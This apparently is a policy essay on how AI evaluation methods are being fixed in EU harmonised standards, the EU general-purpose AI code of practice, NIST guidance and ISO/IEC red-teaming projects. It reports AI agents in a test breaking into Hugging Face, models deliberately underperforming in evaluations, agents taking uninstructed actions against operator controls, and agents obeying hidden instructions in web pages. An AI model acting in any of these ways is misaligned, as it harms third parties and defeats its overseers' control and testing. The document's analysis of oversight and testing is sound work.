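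In autumn 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. On 30 September they postponed new projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs for a JTC 21 group that tries to widen participation. In mid-October, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked for a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that any draft that did well in the public enquiry would skip the formal vote, and that JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version.

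Postponing the comments risks freezing flawed tests in place. Suppose a national expert points out during the enquiry that a test misses an important kind of failure. If the draft has enough support, CEN and CENELEC can publish it anyway, and companies will start to organise their compliance around a test with a known flaw. JTC 21 is supposed to begin the next version immediately after publication, which is more than many older testing regimes offered, but the boards set no date for finishing it.

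The draft standard on quality management was the first to go to enquiry, and it failed to win approval. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that when the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, too few national members were in favour, and those members represented too little of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, and JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London to discuss disputed replies to them.

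CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October, almost three and a half years after the original request. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, describes it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act to appear in the Journal. The other requested standards were still in development that month.

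Lawmakers had meanwhile postponed the duties, partly because the standards were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and education apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from 2 August 2028. Neither date will move automatically if the standards are late again, so JTC 21 will remain under pressure to finish.

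The transition rules also give companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities are treated separately. A provider would have to weigh a major improvement in 2028 against the cost of bringing the whole system under the Act. Vendors of certified cryptographic modules face a similar choice when they find a flaw.

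### Which drafts could freeze a test

A standard can freeze an evaluation method only if it prescribes a particular test or metric. If it instead requires a company to choose a suitable test, justify the choice and review it regularly, the company can switch to a better test without waiting for the committee to revise the standard.

EN 18286 contains little that could freeze early evaluation methods. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. The standard therefore concerns how a company organises its work, and the company could follow it using any of several tests.

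JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, so the table relies on public summaries and titles. The summaries come from ETUC's February 2026 newsletter. The titles of the cybersecurity and computer vision drafts come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg.

| Draft | Subject | Public description | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | How to identify and reduce risks, and how to judge whether the measures are sufficient | A process |
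| prEN 18229-2 (February numbering) | Accuracy and robustness | Terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance | Unclear, as the summary names no test or metric |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | "Specifications" (title only) | Unclear |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias | Possibly metrics |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Metrics and methodology for qualities such as representativeness and completeness | Metrics and a method, but for data |
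| ISO/IEC 23282 | Language systems | Evaluation methods, metrics and requirements for using them | Methods and metrics |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | "Evaluation methods" (title only) | Probably methods |

The risk management draft seems the least likely to freeze early evaluation methods, because the methods it includes assess whether a company's precautions keep risk acceptable rather than score the AI system. The bias draft is harder to classify because "measures" can mean measurements or actions. If it means measurements, the standard could determine which definition of fairness companies use in their reporting, even though a system can look fair by one definition and unfair by another.

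A standard that prescribes an accuracy metric could cause harm. Suppose one patient in 100 has a disease, and a standard defines accuracy as the share of correct answers. A program that declares everybody healthy scores 99% and finds none of the sick patients. A process standard would instead require the company to choose a metric that suits the medical purpose and justify the choice. This gives companies more room to pick a metric that makes their product look good, but it also lets them correct a bad one quickly.

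The draft on accuracy and robustness, one of the most relevant to testing, was about to go to the Commission in February 2026. By July, the Luxembourg data sheet used its number, 18229-2, for a draft on transparency and listed no separate draft on accuracy and robustness. The data sheet covers only 17 of JTC 21's 35 ongoing projects, so the draft may have been renumbered and left out of the selection. It is still one of the hardest drafts for outsiders to follow.

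ISO/IEC 23282 offers companies several methods for testing language systems and guidance on choosing among them. This is less rigid than a single compulsory test, but the options won't include methods invented after publication. The standard is an international project, and European standards can adopt or refer to international ones. The main ISO/IEC committee on AI is also working on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks and on a series about testing AI. A European standard that appears to prescribe only a process could therefore still fix a test by referring to one of these documents.

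### Standards without a state of the art

Smith blames the delay partly on the request itself. He writes that the regulator wants standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art." The Commission, however, values the standards process for producing specifications that reflect the state of the art. Where no state of the art exists, a committee can either write a process standard or choose an immature test and give it legal weight. The risk management draft takes the safer course of a process standard, but the drafts on language systems and computer vision seem to go further into test methods.

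Missing science explains only part of the delay. Companies have used quality management systems for decades, and ISO and IEC published an international management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. The Commission rejected it for use under the AI Act because its overall aim and its concept of risk differed from the Act's. JTC 21 wrote a new standard, and the draft failed its first vote even though the subject was fairly well understood. Experts may take longer to agree on accuracy or robustness because they will disagree about technical questions as well as legal ones.

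### Speed and consensus

Some people involved in the standards work worry more about haste than delay. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among hundreds of experts from 35 countries over working methods, participation and governance. He sees a tension between meeting the legal timetable and producing technically sound standards with broad support.

The failed vote on quality management is somewhat reassuring because it shows that national members can still stop a draft under the faster procedure. But the decision to postpone comments applies to drafts that pass, so a draft with broad support and a serious technical flaw would get less scrutiny than an unpopular one. Consensus is also a poor guide to whether a test works; the Draize eye test, for example, had broad official acceptance for decades.

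Smith describes proving compliance without a cited standard as more complex and costly. This is a good argument for publishing process standards quickly, because they let companies use better tests as they appear. The argument is much weaker for standards that name a specific test. JTC 21 could publish the process requirements first and leave specific tests in guidance until evaluators have more experience with them.

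### The October 2026 reform proposal

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system. The Brussels Times reports that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines for requested standards. The Commission could also use more technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies, and the proposal would clarify when the Commission can write common specifications. Parliament and the Council still have to examine it.

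The proposed four-year average wouldn't have shortened the process for EN 18286, which took less than four years from request to citation. For the remaining AI standards, four years from the original request would end in May 2027, seven months before the first high-risk duties apply. Four years would still be slow for revising an AI test.

The proposal would also let interim outputs support compliance before the full standard is ready. According to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice*, a Romanian news report, the aim is to bring innovative products to market sooner. With AI, JTC 21 might try out a test for a year and improve it before putting it in a standard, or companies might build their compliance around the interim version and then resist changes in the final one. An expiry date on each interim output would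 make the first outcome more likely. The wider use of outside specifications looks more promising for keeping tests current, because a specialist group could update its own test without waiting for JTC 21.

### Who gets to see the choice of test

JTC 21's minutes and participant lists aren't public. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this in 2025. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) had argued that large technology companies dominate the committee and want permissive standards.

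The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This figure comes from a survey that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered, and ETUC cautions that the results may not be fully representative. Headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay an engineer to work on a draft full-time while a charity's expert attends only occasional meetings. The Commission defended industry's central role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

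The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect before citation, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't fully satisfied. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness. On 27 November she called on the Commission to ensure greater transparency from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

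Publishing JTC 21's minutes would make outdated tests easier to replace and the committee more accountable. If the minutes showed that JTC 21 chose a test because nothing better existed in 2026, outsiders could see that this reason no longer held once a better test appeared. A member state could then cite the minutes when challenging the standard.

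## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply on 2 August 2025. No harmonised standard was ready by then, and the first one for the Act took effect only in October 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the Act lets these developers rely at first on a code of practice, which standards may later replace. If no adequate code had existed by the August 2025 deadline, the Commission could have written common rules.

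Drafting took nine to twelve months, depending on the start date used. The European Commission dates the process to July 2024, while artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the drafting itself to October. Thirteen independent experts led the work, with more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), their chairs wrote that they had had little time since receiving comments on the first draft, so they had mainly clarified the text, added essential details and refined their approach to proportionality. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code was originally due in May 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

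### What signing brings

A company that signs the code has simpler dealings with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Office will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. The Commission expects a company that doesn't sign to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code's. Such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The code therefore influences testing even at companies that reject it. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, reports that Meta declined to sign, citing the effect on innovation in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

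*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes signatories as having a presumption of conformity, like companies that follow a harmonised standard. According to the code's own statement of objectives, however, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

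### What the safety chapter fixes and what it leaves open

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one of these. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must evaluate the model for each risk before release and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

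| Subject | What the chapter fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing | Which tests to run, such as benchmarks, red teaming or human uplift studies |
| Rigour | Accurate results that hold outside the test and that others can reproduce | How to demonstrate this |
| Elicitation | At least as much skill as likely misusers have, and conditions that match expected use | Which techniques to use, such as more computing time or further training |
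| Testers | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk | Whom to appoint, with a PhD or three years' experience as examples of qualifications |
| Time and resources | Enough to design, run and check the tests | How much, with at least 20 business days as a guide for most tests |
| Outside testers | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Which evaluators to use |
| Acceptable result | Measurable levels of risk and a safety margin | Where to set them |

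The chapter names no benchmark and sets no pass mark, so little in it could become outdated as the Draize test did. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises this openness, arguing that the code gives companies too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working system.

Some of the requirements are demanding. Developers must try to prevent a model from deliberately underperforming in a test, and must give testers adequate access, which can include a version with few or no safeguards. Their report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results independently. The chapter's reproducibility requirement favours benchmarks, but it also requires open-ended testing, which partly offsets this.

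The rules on outside evaluators are weaker. An evaluator must not depend financially on the developer, but the developer still chooses the evaluator. Vendors of Common Criteria products used the same freedom to look for lenient laboratories. The developer must explain its choice to the AI Office. If it can't find a qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, provided that it searched early and allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The chapter's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

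### How a state-of-the-art clause works

*Article 55* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Being standardised and being state of the art can conflict, and the code emphasises the state of the art. It defines best practice as the methods that developers themselves accept as best, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

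Suppose the best test of a model's hacking ability in 2026 is a set of short exercises, and in 2027 researchers build a simulated company network that reveals abilities the exercises miss. If a standard had named the exercises, a committee would have to revise it. The code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so developers would have to use the simulated network, or something equally good, without any change to the code.

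The clause can also affect models already on the market. Developers must update their report on a model if they have reason to think their argument for its safety no longer holds, and the chapter lists a major improvement in evaluation methods as one possible reason. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially alters its abilities must do a new assessment before release, but can reuse any earlier work that still applies. Unlike the vendor of a cryptographic module, the developer doesn't have to wait for an official to approve the result. This makes repairs faster, but the AI Office may discover a poor assessment only after release.

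The chapter's principle of innovation in AI safety and security goes a little further, acknowledging that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". It welcomes alternatives that achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently. A developer would still have to show that the outcomes are at least equal, which was very hard to do for the new eye tests.

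### Who decides what the state of the art is

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the code explains how to identify the state of the art, settle competing claims about it or decide when expectations should change. Marta Ziosi, a co-author, had helped draft the code as a vice-chair.

Without an answer, the easiest choice is whatever the AI Office accepted last time. If a developer uses a test in March and the Office doesn't object, the developer can use it again in September and cite the precedent, whereas a new test might prompt questions or produce a worse result. An official who wants to reject the old test has to show that a better one exists and that the developer could have used it. That is hard if the better test belongs to a competitor, because developers send their full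 reports to the Office and publish at most a summary. But the official can still ask the developer to justify its choice of method, and the chapter requires developers to record their reasons.

A state-of-the-art clause requires developers to keep up with the field, but even the best available tests may be unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence that practices for managing AI risks work in the real world.

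There is little evidence so far that companies have settled on the same tests. For biological risks, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that developers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that their results are difficult to compare. Each company may still have settled into its own routine. Requiring everyone to use the same test would make comparison easier, but it would also risk freezing that test.

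The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) recommends that the AI Office assess new methods, with help from the EU's panel of independent scientists. A method would have to be feasible, proportionate and open to independent checking. The Office would keep a register of methods that currently count as state of the art. The register would answer many of the developers' questions, but it would also make registered methods the safe choice for them. The OECD got companies to abandon the old LD50 test only by deleting its guideline, so the AI Office would need to remove outdated entries as well as add new ones.

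Meanwhile, the Office is working out parts of the code's meaning with the signatories. On 17 July 2026 they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model. The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office will accept them only in exceptional circumstances and with strong evidence. Evaluators interpreted the Orange Book in a similar way, and vendors complained that they couldn't follow the process. The AI Office published its account of the July meeting within three weeks, which should make its process easier to follow.

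Detailed guidance on company organisation is less risky than detailed guidance on testing. The European Commission's October 2026 study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, contains a checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company. The code already lists arrangements that are presumed sufficient for this purpose. It has no such list for evaluations, where a list could easily freeze early methods.

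### Models "similarly safe" to an earlier one

Developers release many versions of their models, and a full outside evaluation of every minor version would waste effort. The code therefore exempts a model from outside evaluation for a particular risk if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If the exemption covers every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

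The reference model must either have completed the code's full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. An older model can thus serve as the reference without any assessment under the code, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
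- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Under the benchmark condition, the developer benefits from a low score, which is unusual for a compliance target. The developer therefore has little reason to try hard to bring out the new model's abilities, although the code requires it to. A saturated benchmark would also help the developer by hiding any gain in ability. The code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, but someone again has to decide which benchmarks qualify.

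Short benchmarks can also miss a real difference by chance. Suppose the reference model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the new model has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly. The new model would still score 70 or lower about 15% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, it would almost never score 70% or lower. The code requires a safety margin that allows for measurement errors, so a developer using a short benchmark should claim the exemption only if its model scores clearly lower than the reference model.

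*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web version by one of the vice-chairs, words the benchmark condition more strictly than the official text. It requires benchmarks to cover both general abilities and abilities specific to the risk. The official text, which prevails, requires only "relevant" benchmarks, so a developer has more room to choose one that misses the important change.

It is also debatable whether a model that used the exemption can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in ability could accumulate without any outside evaluation. Ten increases of 2% compound to about 22%, even if each seems immaterial. However, if a reference model loses its status, perhaps because a better test reveals a danger, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped under the exemption.

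### What changed in the drafts

The second draft set a share of engineering hours, a commitment that the position paper in the German lobby register opposed. The final code instead requires "appropriate" resources.

The number of safety commitments also fell, from 16 in an earlier draft to ten, though the drafters may have merged some of them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant statements in documents from at least five companies for most of the measures in those 16 commitments. Much of that draft therefore described things that several companies already claimed to do or had discussed. This made the code easier to adopt, but it also meant that the code started partly from what the industry found acceptable.

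Companies objected to losing control over how they manage risk, while civil society groups have worried about leaving too much to the companies. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three such groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and, after asking about incidents, to run its own evaluations and impose fines if necessary. These positions are hard to reconcile because fixed tests are easier for outsiders to check but harder to keep current than flexible duties.

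*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. The compromise was that developers should consider both, but the list of four compulsory risks barely mentions fundamental rights. For example, a developer must always test whether its model can help with biological weapons, but has to test for discrimination only if its own analysis identifies discrimination as a systemic risk of the model.

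### The review every two years

The Commission has promised to review the code at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. It may also propose a faster procedure for updates. As of late November 2026, it doesn't appear to have announced the start of either. Its questions and answers on the code, last updated in July, give no starting date.

A two-year cycle would be slow for replacing a named test, but most of the code's testing duties can stay as they are when a test becomes outdated. The details are more likely to need revision. For example, twenty business days may be too short if evaluators have to observe AI agents on tasks that last for weeks. The list of four compulsory risks may also need additions, which can't be made through the state-of-the-art clause.

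A revised code won't automatically bind the companies that signed the first one. The Commission will invite them to sign the new version, and they can withdraw from the code at any time. The AI Office may lose signatories if it makes the text much stricter, so it has a reason to raise its expectations through guidance instead of revising the code.

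## Voluntary guidance: NIST and the network of AI institutes

The EU's code of practice puts some pressure even on companies that refuse to sign it. US guidance on testing AI models has no such backing. Much of it comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. CAISI can therefore replace its advice freely as methods improve, but that advice may become hard to change once contracts, courts, insurers or statutes refer to it.

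### NIST AI 800-2

On 30 January 2026, CAISI released a draft guideline called NIST AI 800-2. It concerns automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs the test and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the contents as "preliminary best practices" in three groups:

1. Defining what the evaluation is for and choosing benchmarks that fit.
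2. Designing the procedure and running it.
3. Analysing and reporting the results.

The practices concern how to choose and run a benchmark, so they could outlast any particular set of questions. For example, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Kristen Smith, 2026) says evaluators should record whether a benchmark measures an ability directly or measures a stand-in for it, and should report a margin of error. They should also think carefully before giving a model internet access, because the model may look up the answers.

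CAISI was unusually open about how unsettled its advice was. It asked commenters which practices were emerging and which were already established, and its draft labels some as emerging, such as releasing transcripts of what a model did during a test. If the final version keeps these labels, a committee that later writes a standard could adopt the established practices and leave out the emerging ones.

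Comments closed on 31 March. By early December, NIST didn't appear to have published a final version. Evaluation methods advanced while comments were still open. In February, NIST published another report, NIST AI 800-3, on a statistical technique that often gives a more precise margin of error than current techniques do. The report demonstrates it on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

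### What a single score hides

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), one of the more detailed responses, researchers at Princeton University argue that today's benchmarks measure accuracy almost exclusively and neglect reliability. A reliable system, in their sense, behaves consistently, copes with small changes such as a reworded instruction, recognises when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe harm when it does.

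Suppose two AI agents each solve 70 of 100 tasks. One solves the same 70 every time, while the other has a 70% chance on every task. Their scores on a single run are the same. Over five runs, the first agent solves 70 tasks every time, but the second solves only about 17 every time, because 0.7⁵ is roughly 0.17. A customer can avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because its failures are unpredictable.

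According to the Princeton researchers, the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They cite more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

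The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the framework they recommend is their own. Running every task five times costs about five times as much as running it once, which matters to a small evaluator. Still, if a regulator had copied the January draft into a rule, developers could probably have complied without measuring reliability.

### The Network's best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the UK's role as coordinator.

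In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice*. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, whose advice NIST had called preliminary, and repeatedly links to the January draft for more detail. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists 800-2 among "existing best practice publications" without mentioning that it was a draft.

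The Network wrote its document for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks, mostly to measure what a model can do. One of its most useful distinctions is between scoring answers and obtaining them. Evaluators should score every model the same way but may need different prompts for different models, since a prompt that suits one may make another look weak. A standard could likewise fix the scoring and let evaluators choose how to obtain answers.

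Evaluators should also hold out some questions while they experiment with prompts and settings, and report results only on the held-out questions. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. In a footnote, it calls this a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Holding out 20% of a 200-question benchmark leaves only 40 questions for the final test. A score of 70% on those 40 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 points on all 200. A contract that copied the percentages without the footnote could require a very imprecise test.

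The document leaves out agent evaluations and red teaming. Its specific reason for leaving out agents is that they raise further questions about their reliability, the software around the model and how to isolate them from other systems. Other publications, including 800-2, cover these questions in more depth. The only reason it gives for leaving out red teaming is the general one that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, yet the Network also excludes red teaming that software can carry out.

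Lack of agreement probably played a part too. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February summary of the members' discussions, describes best practice for testing whole AI systems, rather than models alone, as unsettled. Members and industry representatives also couldn't agree on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be.

Leaving these subjects out keeps immature methods from gaining official approval, but it may also steer new evaluators towards whatever is easiest to automate. The Network recognises a similar danger in automated scoring, which can favour abilities that software can grade over those the evaluator cares about. AISI expects the members to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance.

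### A fixed procedure with new data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, keeps the test procedure separate from the test material. Data providers supply a dataset nobody else can access and a task to perform on it (NIST, 2026). Model providers submit their models, and NIST scores them all on the same data with the same metrics. Because the data stay private, developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. NIST can add new material without negotiating a new procedure.

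The programme is still small. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, its first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme started with results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results.

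AITE's road map has four phases for adding tests but no process for retiring them. In the OECD's toxicity guidelines, additions likewise far outnumber deletions. A leaderboard with hundreds of tasks could easily contain dozens that no longer separate good models from bad ones.

Private data also make mistakes harder for outsiders to find. The Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys in a public customer-service benchmark made AI agents look overconfident. When they used only verified tasks, the agents' scores for predicting their own failures improved in almost every case. With AITE, the data provider and NIST would have to find such errors themselves.

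New data can't fix an unsuitable procedure either. Scoring every model on the same private dataset works well for image analysis, but it can't show how much a model helps a person carry out an attack. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a NIST draft from August 2026, proposes a more flexible approach, with four stages for designing a customised assessment. Each organisation builds its own tests, so the framework freezes fewer methods, but the results will be harder to compare.

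### From break-in to guidance in three months

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the practices include expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, being able to stop the agents quickly, and verifying after an incident that containment works before restarting them.

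Three months is very fast compared with the older testing regimes, but the work began before the break-in. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces it to a White House plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026.

| Starting point | Date | Time until the practices appeared |
|---|---|---|
| White House plan recommends work on AI incident response | July 2025 | 15 months |
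| NIST holds its workshop | May 2026 | 5 months |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 3 months |

Even 15 months is quick for official guidance. NIST's two latest revisions of its general guide to computer security incidents came 13 years apart, in 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). The two periods aren't directly comparable, because the 13 years separate two revisions and the agencies have not yet revised the AI practices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update the general guide to cover AI.

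The agencies could move quickly because they didn't need a formal vote or a citation in an official journal, and they could adapt existing cybersecurity advice. But voluntary guidance isn't always fast, as the unfinished 800-2 shows. The incident practices cover how to contain an agent rather than how to measure its abilities, and it is much easier to agree that a company should cancel stolen passwords than on how to test a model for dangerous skills. So the three months are a poor guide to how quickly NIST could settle a new test method.

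### How voluntary guidance hardens

The incident practices are expressly not legal or compliance guidance, but the National Law Review article predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and that their definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. The lawyers making this prediction cite no ruling to support it, and their profession would benefit if companies took it seriously, but the mechanism they describe is plausible.

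The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that federal agencies now use for AI.) If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies count its actions as instructed. That makes sense in advice about agents that go beyond their instructions, but if an insurer copied the definition into a policy, a company that lost money through hidden instructions might not be covered. A later correction by NIST wouldn't change a policy the company had already signed.

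An insurer that can't judge a company's tests might just ask whether the company follows NIST's practices. A company with a better method would then have to answer no or follow NIST's practices as well. The Box Commons, a little-known group, claims in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting, though the comment is weak evidence of how common this is. But like the insurers behind the US crash ratings, these insurers have a reason to drop questions that don't predict losses. They would first need several years of claims data.

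Government purchasing may turn voluntary guidance into fixed requirements sooner. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a partnership between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many federal agencies. CAISI will help the GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and together they plan to write checklists that other agencies can adopt. If a checklist names a benchmark, vendors will aim for it, as they aimed for C2 ratings when federal policy required them. The GSA's draft contract clause is less likely to freeze a test, because it would give the government a right to evaluate bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing. But a vendor couldn't know in advance what it would have to pass.

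Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the May workshop identified a need for stronger provisions on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, so contract terms on incidents may follow.

Courts are more flexible, because either side can argue that better methods exist. But a developer that followed official guidance has an easy defence against a negligence claim, while one that used another method has to explain it to a judge. Cautious lawyers may therefore recommend the published practices long before any court rules on them.

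A statute that refers to a dated edition of a standard can lock in old methods. FIPS 140-3 uses this kind of reference, to the 2012 edition of an international standard. Referring to the current edition avoids this problem but lets an agency change companies' legal duties without a vote in the legislature. Lawmakers may hesitate to give CAISI that power while its own position is unstable. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

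Guidance can also become a formal standard. In 2025, NIST released an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, a text meant to give standards bodies a starting point. NIST said the draft should fit with ISO/IEC standards and sensibly asked readers to identify any content "not ready for standardization".

Voluntary guidance could also gain force less visibly, through the EU's code of practice. The Network's document refers to the code's evaluation requirements, and the EU is a member of the Network. A developer could cite the document to argue that its tests are state of the art, and the AI Office would find it awkward to disagree with guidance the EU helped produce. Practices from NIST's January draft could then influence European enforcement even though nobody decided to make them binding.

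## Can AI red teaming be standardised?

The AI institutes' network left red teaming out of its first best-practice document, but ISO and IEC have started two documents that cover it. Red teaming is valuable because testers find failures that nobody had listed, whereas committees write standards by listing things. If a standard lists attacks, developers can prepare for exactly those attacks, and the exercise becomes less useful for finding unlisted failures. But a committee could standardise other parts of the exercise, such as how long testers work and what they report, without naming any attacks.

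### The two ISO/IEC projects

ISO/IEC 42119-7 will offer guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from Serbia's standards body. The guidance will cover identifying risks, planning and running an exercise, and reporting the findings.

ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers both benchmarks and red teaming, but only for systems that answer text prompts with text, such as chatbots. Singapore proposed the standard. In the press release *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the government agency Enterprise Singapore says it expects the standard to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

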